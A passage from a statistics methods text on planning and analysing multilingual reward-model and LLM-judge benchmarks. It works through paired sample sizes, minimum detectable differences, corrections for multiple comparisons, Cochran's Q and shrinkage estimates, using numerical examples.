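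Running each judge more than once on every pair can reduce the number of pairs needed. Suppose two judges are both like the one in the earlier example, which is right half the time on 32% of pairs, so each has a σ² of 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08. If their single verdicts have a discordance rate of 0.2, random variation accounts for 0.16 and lasting disagreement for 0.04. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes about 1,740 pairs with one run each or 700 with four, and more runs cannot reduce the number below about 350. The four-run design uses 2,800 verdicts per judge instead of 1,740, but a verdict costs much less than a new pair in a language where people have to write or check every pair, so four runs will often be the better choice there.

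The gain from averaging over runs may be large. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that randomness between runs usually added more uncertainty to the measured difference between two models than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, averaging over many runs reduced the typical paired standard error from 4 points to between 1 and 2. Wang's models were solving problems, though, and it is unclear whether judges vary as much between runs.

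### What existing benchmarks can detect

When the number of pairs is fixed, the same formula gives the minimum detectable difference:

δ = 2.80 √(d/n)

The table applies it to benchmarks with results in individual languages. All figures are calculated, in percentage points, assuming equally weighted and independent items.

| Benchmark and part | Pairs per language | d = 0.1 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
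| M-RewardBench, all | 2,869 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| M-RewardBench, Reasoning | 1,430 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| CARB, average language | 860 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| M-RewardBench, Safety | 736 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| M-RewardBench, Chat-Hard | 407 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| M-RewardBench, Chat | 296 | 5.1 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| MM-Eval, Safety | 91 | 9.3 | 13.1 | 16.1 |

Some of these figures are optimistic. If the four sections of M-RewardBench count equally, the minimum detectable difference for the overall score at d = 0.2 is 2.8 points, not 2.3. For Reasoning, with equal weights for mathematics and code, it is between 3.6 and 5.7 points, depending on how consistently one model's lead recurs across the six versions of a coding problem. PRIMEAPE's 200 Yoruba comparisons could detect a difference as small as 8.9 points if they were independent. If they are worth only 56 independent comparisons, as estimated earlier,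 the minimum is about 17 points.

The minimum detectable difference is larger than the smallest difference that can be significant. If the true lead is 1.96 standard errors, a test will miss it about half the time. Wang gives 8 points as the minimum detectable difference between typical models on HumanEval with paired single runs, but that is the threshold for significance. The true difference must be about 11 points to be detected with 80% power.

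This calculation is most useful for interpreting a result that is not significant. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) used 172 items to test a change to how chatbots store memories, and measured a non-significant effect of 0.009. From the standard errors, it calculated that the test could reliably detect only effects of about 0.033 or more. It correctly concluded that the result was at least as consistent with a real effect too small to detect as with no effect. It also estimates that detecting an effect of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many items, but this estimate is weaker because it treats the measured effect as the true one.

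*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that measures how much a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its prompt, makes a related mistake. It calls a result underpowered if the minimum detectable effect exceeds the measured effect, as it did for 10 of 24 judges on factuality, 13 of 20 on preference and 13 of 24 on relevance. But this only checks whether the measured effect is below 2.8 standard errors, so it restates the p-value. A result with a p-value of 0.02 would count as underpowered. Comparing the minimum detectable effect with the smallest effect that matters is more informative. *JudgeSense* does set that smallest effect, at 0.02, but acknowledges choosing it after seeing the first judge's results.

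A paper can avoid both problems by reporting the minimum detectable difference next to the number of items. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looks for biases that language models don't mention in their reasoning, does this for McNemar's test with 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs.

### Estimating the discordance rate

The best way to estimate d is with a pilot in which both models judge a small sample of the planned kind of pairs in the planned language. The estimate can be quite uncertain. If 20 of 100 pilot pairs are discordant, the 95% Wilson interval for d runs from 13% to 29%, and the number of pairs needed to detect a 3-point difference could be from 1,160 to 2,520. With 80 discordant pairs out of 400, the range for the number of pairs needed narrows to 1,430 to 2,110.

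*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding a margin for this uncertainty. A reasonable margin is to plan with a value of d that the true value has only about a 20% chance of exceeding. For 20 discordant pairs out of 100, this value is about 0.236, which raises the plan from 1,740 pairs to 2,060. The tester can also recount the discordant pairs halfway through and adjust the target, as long as nobody looks at which model is ahead. Adding pairs until the lead becomes significant is invalid, because it will eventually produce a significant result even for two equally good models.

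A pilot of 100 pairs is too small to estimate δ. With d = 0.2, the standard error of the lead is 4.5 points, so a measured lead of 3 points gives almost no information about the true lead.

Results on an existing benchmark can replace a pilot. In Card and colleagues' data on 144 models, agreement rates on the development questions of SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, predicted those on the test questions almost perfectly (r = 0.99), but both sets of questions came from the same source. M-RewardBench is public, so for the languages it covers, running both models on its pairs is probably better than using an agreement rate from English.

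A tester without item-level results can guess d from the models' accuracies. Wang found that the variance of the difference between two models with similar accuracy p was usually close to p(1 − p), so d is approximately p(1 − p) too. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results. The standard error of a difference is then about the same as that of a single score, which makes published tables easy to read. Card and colleagues fitted a line to the agreement between ten strong models on GLUE, a collection of English language tests. In their fit, agreement is 0.41 plus 0.58 times the accuracy of the weaker model, minus 0.47 times the gap between the models. The table compares these guesses, and its last column assumes a gap of one point.

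| Accuracy | d if errors are unrelated | d from Wang's rule | d from Card and colleagues' fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 36% | 18% | 15% |
| 90% | 18% | 9% | 7% |
| 95% | 10% | 5% | 4% |

Neither rule is based on reward models. Wang used only tests with right or wrong answers and did not correct for clusters. The GLUE models were classifiers from 2018 to 2020. Two reward models trained on the same preference data might agree more than the rules predict, and a classifier and an LLM judge might agree less. Wang's rule is safer for planning because it gives a larger sample size.

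### Models close to a perfect score

As models improve, they disagree on fewer pairs, so d falls. A smaller d makes a lead of a given size easier to detect, but leads also shrink, and the formula squares them.

Suppose a new reward model removes one fifth of the old model's errors. If the old model's accuracy is 80%, the new model leads by 4 points, and detecting that lead takes about 790 pairs under Wang's rule for d. If the old model is at 90%, the same relative improvement is 2 points and takes 1,770 pairs. At 95% it takes 3,730, and at 98% it takes 9,600. Each time the old model's error rate halves, the number of pairs needed to detect the same relative improvement roughly doubles. A benchmark that could separate the reward models of 2024 may therefore be too small to separate their more accurate successors.

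The GLUE results show the same pattern. Two of its tests, MRPC and SST-2, are similar in size, with 1,725 and 1,821 items. In May 2020 the best models scored 92.0% on MRPC and 97.2% on SST-2, and Card and colleagues estimated the minimum detectable improvement at 1.62 points on MRPC and 1.02 on SST-2. (The simple formula, with d from their fit, also gives 1.62 for MRPC.) But in a regression on published results, improvements were also smaller when the previous best model was more accurate, by 0.26 points for each additional point of accuracy. On WNLI, with 147 items and a best score of 94.5%, the estimated minimum detectable improvement was 5.26 points, so only a nearly perfect model could have shown a reliable improvement.

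Some parts of RewardBench leave little room to outscore a strong model. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B scores 96.9% on the 358 English Chat pairs, so no rival can lead it by more than 3.1 points. If two models disagree on 3% of the pairs (d = 3%), the minimum detectable difference is about 2.6 points. Adding pairs of the same difficulty would reduce that minimum slowly. Harder pairs, on which the models still make mistakes, would leave more room for a lead, but they would also change what the benchmark measures.

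### When to simulate instead

The sample-size formula has the same weaknesses as the standard error it is based on. With 91 pairs, d = 0.2 and a true lead of 13 points, it predicts 80% power, but the exact McNemar test has about 77%. The error can be much larger when pairs are clustered. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, argues that standard power formulas fail when observations depend on one another, and recommends simulation.

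Card and colleagues describe a general procedure:

1. Choose the significance test and write down the assumed truth, including δ, d and any clusters or weights.
2. Generate an artificial dataset of the planned size from those assumptions.
3. Run the test on it.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The power is the share of datasets in which the result is significant and favors the right model.

In a simulated comparison of reward models A and B on independent preference pairs, A wins each pair with probability (d + δ)/2, B wins with probability (d − δ)/2, and otherwise neither wins. Here d is the probability that either model wins a pair, and δ is A's win probability minus B's. Card and colleagues' code collection, *NLP power analysis*, includes a notebook for accuracy comparisons.

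When comparisons are clustered, the simulation has to generate whole clusters. One way is to adjust the pilot results so that the average lead equals δ, then draw problems with replacement, each with all its versions. Another is to simulate from a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that gives each problem its own difficulty. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), at the US standards agency NIST, use such models to measure the uncertainty of benchmark scores, and *The Dice Roll Method* recommends simulating from the same model that the tester will later fit to the real data. Both methods need a pilot with enough clusters. Four instructions with ten comparisons each provide 40 comparisons but little information about how instructions differ.

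In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulates evaluations with fewer than 100 items and, like Bowyer and colleagues, warns against bootstrap intervals at that size. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items. This limit is much lower than anything in the tables above because it marks only the size below which the calculations can't be trusted. A valid test on 15 preference pairs would still miss nearly all the differences between reward models that matter in practice.

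### Two rules of thumb

In *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?*, Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) conclude that 250 or more samples per language give reliable results. They tested a Llama 3.1 model in seven languages on random samples of 10 to 500 questions. Its accuracy stabilized between 250 and 500 questions, while the standard error fell.

But the standard error falls gradually, with the square root of the sample size, so there is no threshold at 250. For a model at 50% accuracy, it is 3.2 points with 250 questions and 2.2 with 500. A curve of accuracies will look flat once the error is small compared with the height of the chart, but the error can still be large compared with the difference between two models. With 250 preference pairs and d = 0.2, the minimum detectable difference is 7.9 points.

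Hengle and colleagues also infer that their results are statistically significant because they used 500 questions per language. But significance also depends on the size of the difference. At d = 0.2, 500 questions are enough to detect a difference of 5.6 points or more. In Vietnamese, two of their retrieval methods score 41.5% and 40.4% on long texts, and 500 questions are far too few to establish which is better.

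Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which his formula gives 969 questions for a 3-point difference and a variance of 1/9. That variance is for the difference between continuous scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, which could be the probabilities a judge assigns to the correct letter. Right-or-wrong results usually vary more. With d = 0.2, 1,000 pairs have only 56% power to detect a 3-point difference, and the minimum detectable difference is 4.0 points. The 1,000-question minimum works for preference pairs only if d is about 0.115 or less.

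The example also contains an arithmetic error. Miller assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores. Each score has a variance of 1/12, so the variance of the difference is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12, not 1/9, and the formula gives about 730 questions. The same error affects his example of repeated runs. He reports that going from one run to ten on 198 questions reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, but with the corrected variance it falls from 12.9 to 6.8. The general formula is unaffected.

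A thousand pairs per language is a sensible starting point for a benchmark meant to separate models that differ by 4 or 5 points. Separating models that differ by 2 points takes about 2,000 pairs at d = 0.1 and about 4,000 at d = 0.2.

### Significant results from weak tests

In 2020, when researchers in language processing mostly compared classifiers and translation systems, Card and colleagues examined 57 claims of a new best result on GLUE tasks. The claims came from 14 papers, most of which reported no significance test. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant. On the three smallest test sets, the average claimed improvement was below the minimum detectable one. On SST-2, for example, the average was 0.57 points and the minimum was 1.02. The larger test sets were better able to detect the claimed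 improvements. On QQP, with 390,965 items, the average improvement of 0.36 points was well above the minimum of 0.11.

Studies with human raters were even less able to detect real differences. The most common design at a major conference in 2019 had three people rate each of 100 items. Under typical conditions, this design could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *Human evaluations in NLP are even more under-powered than you think*, argued that treating ratings as if the steps between them were equal makes the problem worse.

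These calculations predicted later results reasonably well. On the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard, 19 of 143 submissions improved enough on the development questions to suggest at least 80% power, and 14 of those 19 (74%) were significantly better on the test questions. Only three of the other 124 were. Reporting has remained poor, however. A survey that Arawjo cites found that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

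A weak test can miss real differences, and it exaggerates the ones it finds. In Card and colleagues' simulated example, the true lead is 2 points and d is 0.1. With 500 items, the standard error is 1.4 points, so a lead has to reach about 2.8 points to be significant. Every significant result in the right direction therefore overstates the true lead by at least 39%. The test reaches significance only 25% of the time, and significant results overstate the lead by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, that factor falls to 1.1.

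The exaggeration is larger on a test the size of MM-Eval's Safety subset. With 91 pairs and d = 0.2, a lead must reach about 9.2 points to be significant. If the true lead is 3 points, about 10% of tests will show a significant difference. By the normal approximation, the leads in those tests average 11 points, and about one in 20 of these leads favors the weaker model. Someone who reads only the significant results would greatly overestimate how much reward models differ in this language.

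When a small test finds a significant lead for one reward model, exaggeration is a greater danger than a false positive. A real lead of 1 or 2 points may be reported as a lead of 10. The Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful Myths* says there is "little theoretical support" for the common claim that significant results from low-powered tests are probably false positives. For a single test at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive is 5% whatever the power. The share of significant results that are false does rise as power falls if many of the compared models are truly equal, but two separately trained reward models will almost never have exactly the same accuracy. After finding a large lead in a small test, the tester should run a larger test, sized to detect a much smaller lead than the one just measured.

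## Testing many models in many languages at once

The sample-size formula covers one comparison planned in advance, but a results table contains many more. With 23 reward models there are 253 pairs, and comparing each pair in 22 language columns, the number in M-RewardBench's table, takes 5,566 tests. If all 23 models were equally accurate in every language, about 278 of these tests would still be significant at the 5% level. If the models instead differed by tiny amounts, which is more realistic, about as many tests would be significant, and nearly half of those would favor the weaker model.

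Small tables have the same problem. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons*, calculate that testing all 15 pairs of six systems gives a better than even chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent.

A correction for multiple comparisons makes each test stricter to limit false positives across the whole set. Some corrections control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. Others control the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives among the significant results, which is a weaker standard. If a tester finds 40 significant differences, there will usually be no false positives among them when the family-wise error rate is held at 5%, but the tester should expect about two when the false discovery rate is held at 5%.

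### Which tests belong together

The family of tests is the set of comparisons over which the tester controls false findings. It should include every comparison that could have produced the claim, even those that nobody reports. Chandrahas, for example, tests whether neighbors in a ranking of nine models really differ. The ranking has only eight pairs of neighbors, but the data determined which models became neighbors, so the correction covers all 36 possible pairs.

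The table shows reasonable families for 23 reward models and 22 languages.

| Claim | Tests | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B in one language, all named beforehand | 1 | None |
| A, named beforehand, is first in one language | 22, one per rival | None, but all must be significant |
| The model at the top of a column is first in that language | 253 | Yes |
| A is worse than in English in these languages | 22 | Yes |
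| These pairs of models change order between languages | 5,566 | Yes |
| A, named beforehand, has the highest average | 22, one per rival | None, but all must be significant |
| A is safe enough in these languages, chosen from the results | 22 | Yes |

A claim that model A beats every rival needs no correction for multiple testing if the tester chose A beforehand. If the claim is false, at least one rival is as good as A, and A can pass every test only if the test against that rival gives a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time. But the claim is hard to establish, because if the tests were independent and each had 80% power, A would beat all 22 rivals less than 1% of the time. In practice most rivals are far behind, so only a few of the tests are in doubt.

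The same reasoning applies to safety. An operator who plans to serve five languages, and will launch only if the model passes in all five, can test each at the 5% significance level. An operator who tests 22 languages and launches in each language where the model passes needs to correct for multiple comparisons, because every additional language is another chance for an unsafe model to pass.

When researchers test for changes in ranking order, their correction for multiple comparisons should account for the choice of languages. Mahmood and colleagues' correction did not, but it would have if they had corrected for all 120 combinations of their 15 pairs of judges and eight languages.

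### The corrections, step by step

In an invented example, reward model A leads B in eight languages. The table lists the p-values from smallest to largest, with the limit each correction sets at the 5% level.

| Language | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| Hindi | 0.004 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| Korean | 0.008 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
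| Polish | 0.027 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| Arabic | 0.028 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| Czech | 0.041 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| French | 0.20 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| German | 0.63 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, A's lead is significant in six languages.

The Bonferroni correction keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive across all the tests, at or below 5%. It does this by dividing 5% by the number of tests, so with eight tests the threshold for each p-value is 0.00625. Only Turkish and Hindi meet it.

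Holm's method gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never yields fewer significant results. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Turkish, Hindi and Korean pass. Polish fails because its p-value of 0.027 is above 0.05/5, or 0.01.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. Its limit for the j-th smallest of k p-values is 0.05 × j/k. The tester finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and counts it and every smaller one as significant. Here that p-value is Arabic's, so five languages pass, including Polish, even though its p-value is above its own limit.

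The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure works the same way but divides each Benjamini–Hochberg limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which is 2.72 for eight tests. Only Turkish and Hindi pass these stricter limits.

The choice between Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg can change which gaps on a real leaderboard count as significant. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to published scores of nine models from 2024 and earlier on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors were not significant: 1.3 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, 1.0 between Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B, and 0.8 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Recalculating from the published accuracies gives uncorrected p-values of about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029. Holm's limit for the smallest of these is 0.0167, so it narrowly fails, and the other two then fail automatically. Benjamini–Hochberg would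 count all three as significant, since its limits for the largest p-values are between 0.047 and 0.05. Chandrahas had only total scores and so used an unpaired test. A paired test on item-level results would probably find all three gaps significant even with Holm's method.

### When the tests share items

Parallel items make tests in different languages dependent. If model A beats model B on a prompt in Spanish, it will often beat B on the Portuguese version too. Tests within a language are also dependent, because A's results are used in all 22 of its comparisons with other models.

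Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Yekutieli remain valid under any dependence, but they lose power. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) explains that many strongly dependent tests carry only as much information as fewer independent ones. In the extreme case where every comparison came out the same in all 22 languages, the 5,566 tests would amount to 253, and a Bonferroni threshold based on 5,566 would be 22 times too strict.

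Benjamini–Hochberg is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. One-sided tests of A against B on parallel items probably meet this condition, as long as A's results relative to B rise and fall together across languages. The guarantee does not cover a family of tests comparing all pairs of models, because a lucky result for B reduces A's lead over B while increasing B's lead over C.

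Two-sided tests don't qualify in general either, though for about twenty years most statisticians believed the procedure controlled the false discovery rate for these tests under any correlation. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved this using an argument that GPT-5.6 Pro found. In the counterexample, the false discovery rate is above 1.04% at a nominal 1%. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, then showed that the worst-case rate at a nominal 5% is at least 6.3%.

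Those cases rely on specially constructed correlations. A more practical concern is that the false discovery rate is an average over many repetitions, so the share of false positives in a single table can be quite different. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, simulated 10,000 tests with a typical correlation of 0.1. The average share of false positives was almost exactly as intended, but its standard deviation between datasets was 58% of that average. Translations of the same items are probably more strongly correlated, which would widen the spread. Benjamini–Hochberg is therefore suitable for deciding which differences deserve a larger test, but Holm is safer for naming the languages in which A beats B.

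A permutation test can recover some of the power that Holm loses, because it measures the dependence from the data. To compare A and B in 22 languages, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. In each language, divide A's lead by its standard error.
2. Toss a coin for each source prompt. If it lands heads, swap A's and B's results on that prompt in all 22 languages.
3. Recompute the 22 ratios and record the largest, ignoring its sign.
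4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, always starting from the original results. The corrected p-value for a language is the share of rounds in which the recorded ratio was at least as large as that language's original ratio.

Swapping a prompt in all languages together preserves the dependence between languages. If prompts form clusters, such as the six versions of a coding problem, the tester has to swap whole clusters.

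How much the permutation test improves on Bonferroni depends on how strongly the leads in different languages are correlated. With Bonferroni, a lead in one of 22 languages is significant if it exceeds 3.05 standard errors. Assuming the same correlation between all languages, the permutation test is calculated to lower this threshold to about 2.93 if the correlation is 0.5, and to 2.67 if it is 0.8. That reduces the number of pairs needed by 6% and 19% respectively, so the permutation test is worth the extra effort only when the correlation is strong.

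Otero and colleagues describe a permutation test for comparing many systems on the same items. It repeatedly shuffles the systems' results within each item and records the difference between the highest and lowest system averages. The corrected p-value for two systems is the share of shuffles in which this difference exceeds the actual difference between the two. In their simulations of identical search systems, with 3 to 10 systems and 10 to 50 queries, this method had a false positive rate close to the intended 5%, while the other corrections had lower rates. They still recommend the Wilcoxon test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which had the most power on real data. For right-or-wrong results, the Wilcoxon test is equivalent to McNemar's test.

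When many models are shuffled together, the 5% guarantee covers only the case where all the models are equal. According to Meinshausen and colleagues, full control is guaranteed if the joint distribution of the p-values for true null hypotheses does not depend on whether the other hypotheses are true. This approximately holds when only A and B are compared in several languages, because each p-value uses only that language's results. The condition fails when 23 models are shuffled together, because the p-value for A against B then also depends on how the other 21 performed. For a table in which some models clearly differ, Holm's method on McNemar p-values is safer.

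### What a correction costs in data

To apply the Bonferroni correction to m tests, replace the 1.96 in the sample-size formula with z, chosen so that a standard normal variable falls outside ±z with probability 0.05/m. The number of pairs needed is proportional to (z + 0.84)². The table shows the results for 80% power in each test and a discordance rate of 0.2.

| Comparisons | Tests | Pairs, relative to one test | Pairs to detect 3 points | Minimum detectable difference with 2,869 pairs |
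|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, one language | 1 | 1.0 | 1,740 | 2.3 points |
| Two models, 22 languages | 22 | 1.9 | 3,370 | 3.2 points |
| Ten models, one language | 45 | 2.1 | 3,740 | 3.4 points |
| 23 models, one language | 253 | 2.7 | 4,630 | 3.8 points |
| Ten models, 22 languages | 990 | 3.1 | 5,330 | 4.1 points |
| 23 models, 22 languages | 5,566 | 3.6 | 6,200 | 4.4 points |

The number of pairs needed rises fastest over the first few dozen tests. It more than doubles between one test and 45, but grows by only 16% between 990 and 5,566. Naming one comparison in advance therefore reduces the number of pairs needed far more than cutting a family from thousands of tests to hundreds.

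Holm needs at most as many pairs as Bonferroni. The number Benjamini–Hochberg needs depends on how many differences are real. If half the tests turn out significant, its limit is 2.5% and each test needs about 1.2 times as many pairs as a test run on its own. If a tenth do, each test needs 1.7 times as many. Benjamini–Yekutieli needs considerably more pairs when the family of tests is large. With 5,566 tests, its limits are 9.2 times stricter than those of Benjamini–Hochberg, so even if half the tests are significant, each needs about 1.9 times as many pairs as a test run on its own.

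### Does accuracy differ between languages at all?

A tester may first want to know whether one model's accuracy varies between languages by more than sampling error. This takes a single test, however many languages there are. For parallel items the test is Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions. Let L be the number of languages, C the number of pairs the model gets right in a given language, R the number of languages in which it gets a given pair right, and N the total number of right answers. Then

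Q = (L − 1) × (L ΣC² − N²) / (L N − ΣR²)

where the first sum runs over languages and the second over pairs. If accuracy is the same in all languages, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with L − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose a classifier judges 736 parallel Safety pairs in three languages. It gets 620 right in Spanish (84.2%), 601 in Hindi (81.7%) and 589 in Turkish (80.0%). It is right in all three languages on 540 pairs, in exactly two on 70, in exactly one on 50 and in none on 76. The total number of correct judgments, N, is 1,810, and ΣR², the sum over pairs of the squared number of languages judged correctly, is 5,190. Cochran's Q is then 12.2, above the 5% threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom (p = 0.002), so the classifier's accuracy differs between languages. Only the 120 pairs with mixed results contribute to the denominator of Q, just as only discordant pairs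 count in McNemar's test.

If each language had separate items, the right test would be an ordinary chi-squared test on the counts of right and wrong answers by language. With the same totals, it gives a statistic of 4.5 and a p-value of 0.11, which is not significant. Using this test on parallel items would ignore the fact that the same items appear in every language. On benchmarks with separate items, a significant result could mean either that the model is less accurate in one language or that the items in that language are harder.

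A significant Cochran's Q doesn't identify which language differs. To find out, the tester needs tests between languages, corrected for multiple comparisons, and these are valid even without running Cochran's Q first. Cochran's Q also assumes that the pairs are independent, so a permutation test that shuffles the languages within each problem is better for coding problems with six versions.

### Counting the languages in which A wins

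Papers often count the languages with a p-value below 5% and report that one model beats another in, say, 11 of 23 languages. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) show how unreliable this count is in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*. They simulated 100 independent datasets on which two systems were equally good, and counting this way still gave at least one false win in 96% of simulations.

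Their alternative tests whether A is better in at least u of N languages, for u = 1, 2, 3 and so on. With the p-values sorted from smallest to largest, the p-value for "at least u" is

(N − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎

where p₍ᵤ₎ is the u-th smallest. The tester increases u until the result exceeds 5%. The last u before that is the number of languages to report, and the probability of overstating the true number is at most 5%.

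The p-values have to be one-sided because the question is whether A beats B. In the eight-language example, A leads in every language, so the tester halves each two-sided p-value. The adjusted p-values are 8 × 0.0005 = 0.004 for at least one language, 7 × 0.002 = 0.014 for at least two, 6 × 0.004 = 0.024 for at least three and 5 × 0.0135 = 0.068 for at least four. The tester can report that A beats B in at least three of the eight languages, and can use Holm's method to identify them as Turkish, Hindi and Korean.

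Dror and colleagues also give a more powerful version, based on Fisher's method of combining p-values, which would find six languages here. But it is not valid on M-RewardBench, because it requires independent datasets, and they count a dataset as dependent if it is a transformation of another, as a translation is. In a second simulation with no real differences, where two thirds of the tests were correlated, Fisher's version produced at least one false win 23% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the version above.

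The paper's main multilingual example shows why the direction of each difference matters. It compares two systems for labeling parts of speech, MIMICK and CHAR→TAG, in 23 languages. The simple count gives 11 wins for MIMICK, the Fisher version 16 and the cautious version 6. The six identified by Holm's method are Tamil, Hungarian, Basque, Indonesian, Chinese and Czech. But in the paper's accuracy table, CHAR→TAG is ahead in three of these languages, by 3.4 points in Tamil, 1.6 in Basque and 0.5 in Indonesian. Each system therefore has three clear wins.

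### The tested languages and languages in general

All the tests so far concern only the languages in the table. A claim that extends to untested languages is more uncertain because languages differ.

Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, measured this contribution. They split the variance of a model's score into three parts, due to differences between languages, the choice of test items within a language, and randomness between runs. They estimated the second by bootstrapping the items and the third by repeating the runs. The table gives the range of standard deviations across models, in F1 points (on a scale from 0 to 100).

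| Task | Between languages | Test items | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (XQuAD), 12 languages, 4 models | 5.1 to 12.0 | 0.6 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Finding names in text (OpenNER), 61 datasets in 51 languages, 6 models | 6.3 to 14.4 | 1.2 to 1.5 | 0.6 to 1.6 |

They also compared all 15 pairs of models on OpenNER. With the 61 datasets fixed, 13 of the 15 average differences were more than two standard errors from zero. When they drew 10 of the 61 datasets at random each time, only 8 were. The difference between the two best models fell from 2.4 standard errors to 1.2. Part of this decline comes from averaging over fewer datasets, but many multilingual benchmarks cover no more than 10 languages.

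These standard deviations describe single scores, but a comparison of two models depends on how much the difference between their scores varies. Part of the variation cancels when both models score low in the same languages. The XQuAD results include this difference for each language. TowerInstruct-7B and Clarus-7B differ by 6.3 points on average, but the difference ranges from 21.0 points in Thai to 6.4 points in the opposite direction in German. For the 12 tested languages, the standard error of the average difference is between 0.4 and 1.3 points, depending on how strongly errors on translated questions are correlated. For languages in general, the standard error is the standard deviation of the 12 differences divided by √12, or 2.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of 0.3 to 12.3 points.

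Adding items can't reduce this larger standard error very far, but adding languages can. Suppose A's true lead over B varies between languages with a standard deviation of 3 points, the discordance rate is 0.2, and the budget covers 5,000 separately written pairs. The standard error of A's average lead is 1.1 points with 500 pairs in each of 10 languages, and 0.8 points with 100 pairs in each of 50. The second plan is better for claims about languages in general but poor for claims about any single language, where the minimum detectable difference would be 12.5 points.

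The calculation treats the tested languages as a random sample, but benchmark builders choose languages with available translators, translation systems and data, and several are often closely related. An interval for "languages in general" is therefore too optimistic about low-resource languages, which benchmarks tend to leave out.

### Shrinking noisy results toward the average

Corrections for multiple comparisons change which differences count as significant, but not the measured differences themselves. By raising the threshold for significance, they can make the significant leads found in small tests more exaggerated. With 91 pairs and a discordance rate of 0.2, a Bonferroni correction for 22 languages raises the smallest significant lead from 9.2 to 14.3 points.

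A multilevel model changes the estimates themselves. It assumes that A's true leads in the different languages follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation ν, and that each measured lead adds sampling error with standard error s. The estimate for a language is then a weighted average:

estimate = w × measured lead + (1 − w) × μ, with w = ν²/(ν² + s²)

The tester estimates μ and ν from all the languages together. The noisier a language's result, the more the statistical model moves it toward the average. This adjustment is called shrinkage.

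Suppose ν is 3 points and A's average lead is 2 points. On the full M-RewardBench, with 2,869 pairs, s is about 0.8 points and w is 0.93, so shrinkage hardly changes the estimates. With 91 pairs, s is 4.7 points and w is 0.29, and a measured lead of 12 points shrinks to 4.9. On XQuAD, the variance components for single scores give weights of about 0.95 or more, so shrinkage would make little difference.

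If its assumptions hold, shrinkage gives estimates that are closer to the truth on average than the raw results. It also counteracts the exaggeration of large leads in small tests. When a language has so few items that its own results would give a nearly useless estimate, shrinkage improves the estimate by using information from the other languages.

The main objection to shrinkage is that it can hide the languages that most need attention. Suppose a reward model loses 5 points relative to English in the average language and 20 points in Yoruba, measured on 91 pairs. With the same weight of 0.29 on Yoruba's own result, the estimated loss for Yoruba is only 9.4 points. If the model really is much worse in Yoruba than in other languages, that estimate badly understates the loss. Low-resource languages usually have the fewest items, so their results shrink the most, toward an average that mostly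 reflects better-resourced languages.

Adding predictors such as the amount of training text or the script can help, because each language's estimate then shrinks toward the average of similar languages. But ν is hard to estimate from few languages. With 10 precisely measured languages, its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. When the items are parallel, errors recur across translations, so the statistical model needs a separate difficulty for each source prompt, as in the mixed models that Keller and colleagues use.

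Shrunken estimates help predict how large a lead will be in a new test. They should not be used to show that a model meets a safety minimum in a particular language, because good results in other languages could make up for missing evidence in that one. A safety claim should rest on the unshrunken result and its interval. A paper that reports shrunken estimates should print the raw scores and item counts beside them.

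## Putting intervals around ranks

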